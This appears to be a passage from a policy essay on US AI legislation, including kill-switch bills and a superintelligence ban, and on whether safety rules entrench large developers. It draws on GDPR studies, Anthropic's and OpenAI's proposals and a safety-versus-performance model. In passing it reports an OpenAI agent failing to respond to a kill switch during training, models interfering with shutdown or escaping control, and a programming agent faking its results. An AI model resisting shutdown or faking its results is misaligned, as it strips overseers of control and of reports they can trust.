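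Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, is rewriting the bill. Her version would let states keep stricter laws and would require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The audits would cover internal work that rules on model releases miss. Obernolte has not agreed to her changes.

Kill-switch bills have drawn support from both parties, but the bills differ on who would control the switch. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. A bill from Republican Senator John Kennedy would leave control with the companies. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, report that he thought this was the only AI measure Congress could pass soon. A switch would help only if the developer noticed the problem in time and the model could not interfere with the switch.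 Tom's Hardware reports that one OpenAI agent failed to respond when staff activated a kill switch during training.

The superintelligence ban goes furthest. Its sponsors define superintelligence partly by the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when a person tries to stop it. Some current models can already do the first two to some degree, so which models the ban covers would depend heavily on whether a model has to meet every criterion or only some.

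Democrats can't pass any of these alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join all 56 Democrats. Trump can veto whatever passes until January 2029, and he prefers "self-policing" by the industry. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans. According to National Law Review, many of the proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections unless there is a major AI incident. Democrats also disagree among themselves about licensing and liability.

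A measure might pass sooner if sponsors attach it to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the yearly defence budget, which is harder for a president to veto. Public support for regulation could also help. In an Associated Press poll in September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

Congress can also investigate without passing a law. Democratic leaders of House committees have asked five frontier companies to report misalignment and safety incidents to them within 48 hours of detection. Companies can ignore the request for now, but from January the same Democrats will chair those committees and be able to issue subpoenas.

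## Do safety rules protect large AI companies from competitors?

Some of the plans for a federal AI law come from the companies it would regulate. Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill, and OpenAI has published a blueprint for one. Critics find this suspicious, because a rule that is a minor burden for a large company can keep a small one out of the market. The objection matters for alignment as well as for business, because if rules change who builds advanced AI, they also change how hard developers race, how much they reveal and who can check them.

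### Fixed costs and Stigler's theory

If a safety law cost every AI developer $20 million a year for tests, an audit and lawyers, a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a company with $100 million would spend 20%. Much of the cost of a real law would also be fixed, because testing a model for deception takes about as much work whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million. Investors would have a new reason to back the larger company, even though the law treated both the same.

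Large companies may also shape the rules. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit. Keeping out competitors can be worth millions to each of a few companies, so they lobby hard for it, while each customer loses only a few dollars and rarely objects. One of Stigler's examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start since the board's creation in 1938. Economists use the term regulatory capture when an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates instead of the public.

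Regulatory capture can happen even when everyone involved is honest. An AI agency would need staff who understand frontier models, and most such people work or have worked for a handful of companies. Exempting small developers would address the cost problem, but it wouldn't prevent capture if the large companies decided who qualified for the exemption.

### What the EU's data protection law did to small firms

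Among recent technology laws, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides the best evidence. Since May 2018 it has limited how companies use personal data, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) reviewed the research and concluded that the law harmed smaller firms more, though the individual studies vary in how well they support this.

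*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store every quarter from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47%. The number of new apps that went on to reach 10,000 installations fell nearly as much, so the missing apps included some that people would have used. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

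The law probably didn't cause all the disappearances. Google was clearing outdated and copycat apps from its store in the same period, and Apple's store lost only about a tenth of its apps after the law took effect. The fall in new apps is better evidence, because the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store. But the study has no comparison group of exempt apps, since any app with European users had to comply. It also doesn't show that small companies' losses went to large ones.

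Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, looked at that more directly. Websites use outside suppliers for advertising, visitor statistics and video, and a visitor's browser contacts each supplier, so researchers can see which ones a site uses. They checked more than 27,000 sites throughout 2018, through a connection that appeared to be in France. A week after the law took effect, sites had cut 15% of their links to suppliers and were more likely to have kept the big suppliers. The market became 17% more concentrated, mainly to the benefit of Google and Facebook.

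By the end of the year both changes had disappeared, except in advertising, where the market was still about 6% more concentrated. The harm may have been temporary, or websites may have relaxed when they saw nobody was enforcing the law. Regulators didn't fine anyone in this industry until late 2020. Websites had also been adding suppliers for years before the law, so some of the recovery may be growth that would have happened anyway.

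In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021), Jia, Jin and Wagman compared young technology companies in Europe with similar ones in the US and the rest of the world. European companies received fewer investments and less money after May 2018, and the effect was larger for newer companies. DCI, an organisation that publicised this work, reported that monthly deals fell by 26.1% and the average amount raised per deal by 33.8%.

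In a later paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found smaller declines. Deals led by American investors fell by 20.6% in the EU relative to the US. Deals led by European investors fell by 13%, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change. Comparing Europe with the US can also exaggerate Europe's loss. If each starts with 100 deals and ten move from Europe to the US, Europe has lost 10% of its deals but has 18% fewer than the US. The paper had not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors had support from an outside group, Data Catalyst.

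Together these studies make the cost objection plausible for a law that covers almost every company with European customers, however small. A law for a few frontier developers would not impose compliance costs on thousands of start-ups. The websites' behavior is more relevant to AI. Johnson and colleagues suggest that businesses may prefer large suppliers because they expect those suppliers to comply better, which lowers the legal risk. A hospital choosing an AI model might likewise prefer a developer with published audits to a small one that the law doesn't cover. Exempting small developers would spare them regulation without giving customers a reason to trust them.

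### The laws that Anthropic and OpenAI want

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises the Anthropic draft. The size limits in the table come from a policy framework that Anthropic published in June and used as the basis for the bill. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is a set of recommendations, not a draft law. Both companies also backed two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. The table describes these bills as first proposed in 2025.

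| Proposal | Who it covers | Whose powers it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | Developers of very large models that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | States, on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports; federal agencies, on suspending models |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Frontier developers, with no size limit given | States, on any frontier safety risk the federal law covers |
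| SB 813 | Developers that volunteer for certification | Courts, in some lawsuits against certified developers |
| AB 1405 | AI auditors | Nobody's |

Anthropic's draft bill would require Anthropic itself to test its models for serious risks, publish safety plans and admit outside evaluators. The evaluators would have to report any imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Small developers would be exempt from these duties, so the bill doesn't look like an attempt to burden them.

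The bill would give Anthropic protection from governments. Only the Commerce Department could stop a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to do so. The department would have to show that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of causing over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. In June the department suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 with an export-control directive. If the bill's limits also applied to that power, the department could not easily do so again.

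Officials would also struggle to win such a case over a misaligned model before it did harm, because nobody can yet measure whether a model has the wrong goals. The draft may not be Anthropic's final position, since the law Amodei outlined in late November is much stricter and includes a speed limit and a power to block training.

OpenAI would give the government even less power over releases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could only recommend changes. If the center missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. Developers would have to report critical incidents involving deployed models. That rule might not have covered July's attack on Hugging Face, because the attack began in an internal test. OpenAI has since asked California to require monitoring during tests as well.

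*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) is a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, on OpenAI's blueprint of the same title. Khan points out that Congress could cancel state laws immediately, but the federal tests that would replace them don't exist yet. Frontier developers might then spend years with fewer rules than they have now.

OpenAI writes that its plan should reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law". Khan replies that this depends on where the size limit falls and who pays for compliance, and that the plan settles neither. In Khan's view, the audits and evaluations would be a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches just as it is about to join the leading companies.

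There is a case for overriding state laws that doesn't involve protecting large companies from competitors. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), an article by OpenAI's head of global affairs, describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as steps towards a common standard. A single standard would also help small developers, who can least afford to follow several states' rules. But Congress could get most of that benefit by setting a national minimum and letting states go further, and neither company proposes this for frontier safety.

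SB 813 would have let California's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certified developers would have gained a defence in some lawsuits over injury or damage, which would have favoured companies that could afford certification. Because the certifiers would have competed for developers' business, they would also have had a reason to be lenient. AB 1405 is harder to see as serving AI developers' interests, because it would have made AI auditors register with the state and follow rules on conflicts of interest, making it harder for a developer to hire a friendly auditor.

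The companies' plans either exempt small developers or include a promise to do so, and they restrict what the government can do to large ones. This is not much like Stigler's airlines, where the regulator kept newcomers out. The plans fit what Kevin Wei and colleagues heard when they interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 paper on regulatory capture. The experts worried mostly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation with the wrong priorities. In 15 interviews they described companies influencing which issues policymakers take up, in 13 advocacy, and in ten influence over academic research.

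These are opinions, and the paper doesn't measure how often companies get their way. Still, a regulator that can never refuse a large company is probably a greater danger to alignment than one that makes life hard for start-ups.

### Exemptions for small developers

Supporters of regulation say that size thresholds would spare start-ups the costs, and they mostly would. Under the limits in Anthropic's framework, the hypothetical $20 million cost would be at most 4% of AI revenue for a company covered because of its sales, and at most 2% of research spending for one covered because of that spending. A company just below a limit might delay growing past it, but investors who expect billions are unlikely to be deterred by a cost of 4% of revenue.

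Thresholds can also exempt a dangerous model if its developer falls below them. This could easily happen with open-weight models, because a company that gives its models away may earn little from them. California's SB 53 applies only to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues counted as near the frontier in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a twenty-fifth of the law's compute threshold.

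Open-weight developers are also hard to cover, because many of the duties are written for developers that run their own models. A company that has published its model can't switch it off or see how other people use it, and it can report only the incidents it hears about. A law that required shutdown, monitoring and full incident reporting anyway would in effect ban publishing models, which would also set back outside research.

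A law could instead require tests before publication and apply to any model with dangerous capabilities, regardless of its training cost or its developer's revenue. Somebody would have to test each model to find out whether the law covered it, and a poor developer might be unable to pay for that. The government could pay for the first evaluation. The US already does something similar for medicines: a small company can have the review fee waived on its first application.

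### Whether training costs already keep rivals out

Very few companies could build a frontier model even without regulation. If a developer needs to spend $1 billion a year on research, spending $20 million on compliance adds 2% to its costs. A shortage of chips or researchers is a much bigger obstacle. Large companies also collect data from their users, which helps them improve their models.

This is a good answer for companies trying to reach the frontier today, but it gets weaker over time for any given level of capability. If better methods cut the computation needed by two-thirds a year, the estimate Scher and colleagues cite, training that costs $1 billion now would cost about $37 million in three years. The same $20 million for compliance would then raise the cost by more than half, which might well determine whether a small company went ahead.

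The law should still cover that model only if it is still dangerous. Other companies may have learned to defend against it in three years, but becoming cheap to train does not make its goals any safer.

### A model in which strict rules help newcomers

Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt argue in *Safety vs. Performance* (2024) that safety demands can make it easier for newcomers to compete with a large company. In their mathematical model, a company trains a system on examples, labelling some with the most useful answer and the rest with the safest one. The two answers differ, so making the system safer makes it less useful. Regulators and the public watch an established company closely, so it faces a strict limit on unsafe behaviour, while a newcomer faces a looser limit or none.

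In the simplest case, the established company has unlimited data and the newcomer has no safety limit. More data can't help the established company, because its remaining loss of usefulness comes from the safety limit. The newcomer starts with more errors, but they shrink as it collects data, so it eventually catches up. The amount of data it needs, N, is proportional to a power of the loss:

N ∝ G^(−1/ν)

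Here G is the performance the established company loses by meeting its limit, and ν measures how quickly errors fall with more data. If ν is 0.34, an estimate for language models, a rule that quadruples G cuts the data a newcomer needs to about one-sixtieth of the original amount.

Newcomers can also benefit when the established company has limited data. If the established company has little data, a newcomer needs roughly as much to match it. Over a middle range, the amount the newcomer needs grows with the 0.75 power of the established company's data, so if the established company collects 16 times as much, the newcomer needs only eight times as much. Beyond that range, additional data for the established company barely changes how much the newcomer needs.

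But the newcomer's only advantage is that it is allowed to be less safe. Halving the gap between the two companies' safety limits multiplies the data the newcomer needs to catch up by about eight when the gap is wide, and by 15 or more when it is narrow. If the limits were identical, a newcomer could never catch up with a company that has unlimited data.

Exempting small developers is a bad way to increase competition if the goal is alignment, because one of them could overtake the leaders by skipping the safety work that the rule requires of everyone else. If a single misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe, the extra competitor makes things worse. A successful newcomer would presumably grow until the strict rule applied to it, though the model doesn't include that stage, and by then the dangerous system might already exist.

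The model also uses linear regression, which is much simpler than training a language model, and assumes that a newcomer lacks only data. A start-up that can't afford the chips gains little from needing fewer examples. Some safety work also makes a product more useful, such as stopping a programming agent from faking its results. Jagadeesan and colleagues find that newcomers need more data when the safe answer and the useful one are closer together, so strict rules requiring that kind of work would help them less.

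### What fewer developers would mean for alignment

If regulation did leave only two or three frontier developers, that would have some benefits. In Gan's model, two companies race less dangerously than three. Having fewer developers also reduces the chance that at least one is careless. In the earlier example, where each developer had a 90% chance of applying known alignment methods, the chance that all of them do so rises from 66% with four developers to 81% with two. A regulator with limited staff could also examine two companies more thoroughly than ten.

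That calculation assumes the remaining companies stay as careful as before, and they might not. With fewer companies, researchers and auditors would have more reason to keep quiet about poor safety practices. A researcher who objected to one company's practices would have fewer other places to work, and an auditor with two possible clients would risk half its income by offending one of them.

The companies might also share less. Unlike the electricity companies that told each other about reactor problems after Three Mile Island, two surviving AI companies would probably still compete for customers, so each would have good reason to keep its methods secret. Two companies could agree to share safety research more easily than ten could, but they could use the same talks to agree on higher prices or weaker standards.

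If there were only two developers, governments would depend on them as well. Khan warns that whoever understands the technology best can influence an agency that keeps updating its own standards, and almost everyone with that knowledge would work for one of the two. If a country's armed forces and hospitals relied on a single company's AI, officials would hesitate to block its next model, much as Congress hesitated to shut down the Detroit carmakers.

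Concentration would matter even if alignment succeeded, because with fewer developers, fewer people would choose the goals of the most powerful systems. Someone who fears that outcome as much as a misaligned AI would gain little from a rule that reduced the risk of misalignment by increasing concentration.

Governments can slow a race without removing competitors. In Gan's model, a speed limit that delays all three companies by a year lowers the risk slightly more than removing one company, which would also give the other two a larger share of the power.
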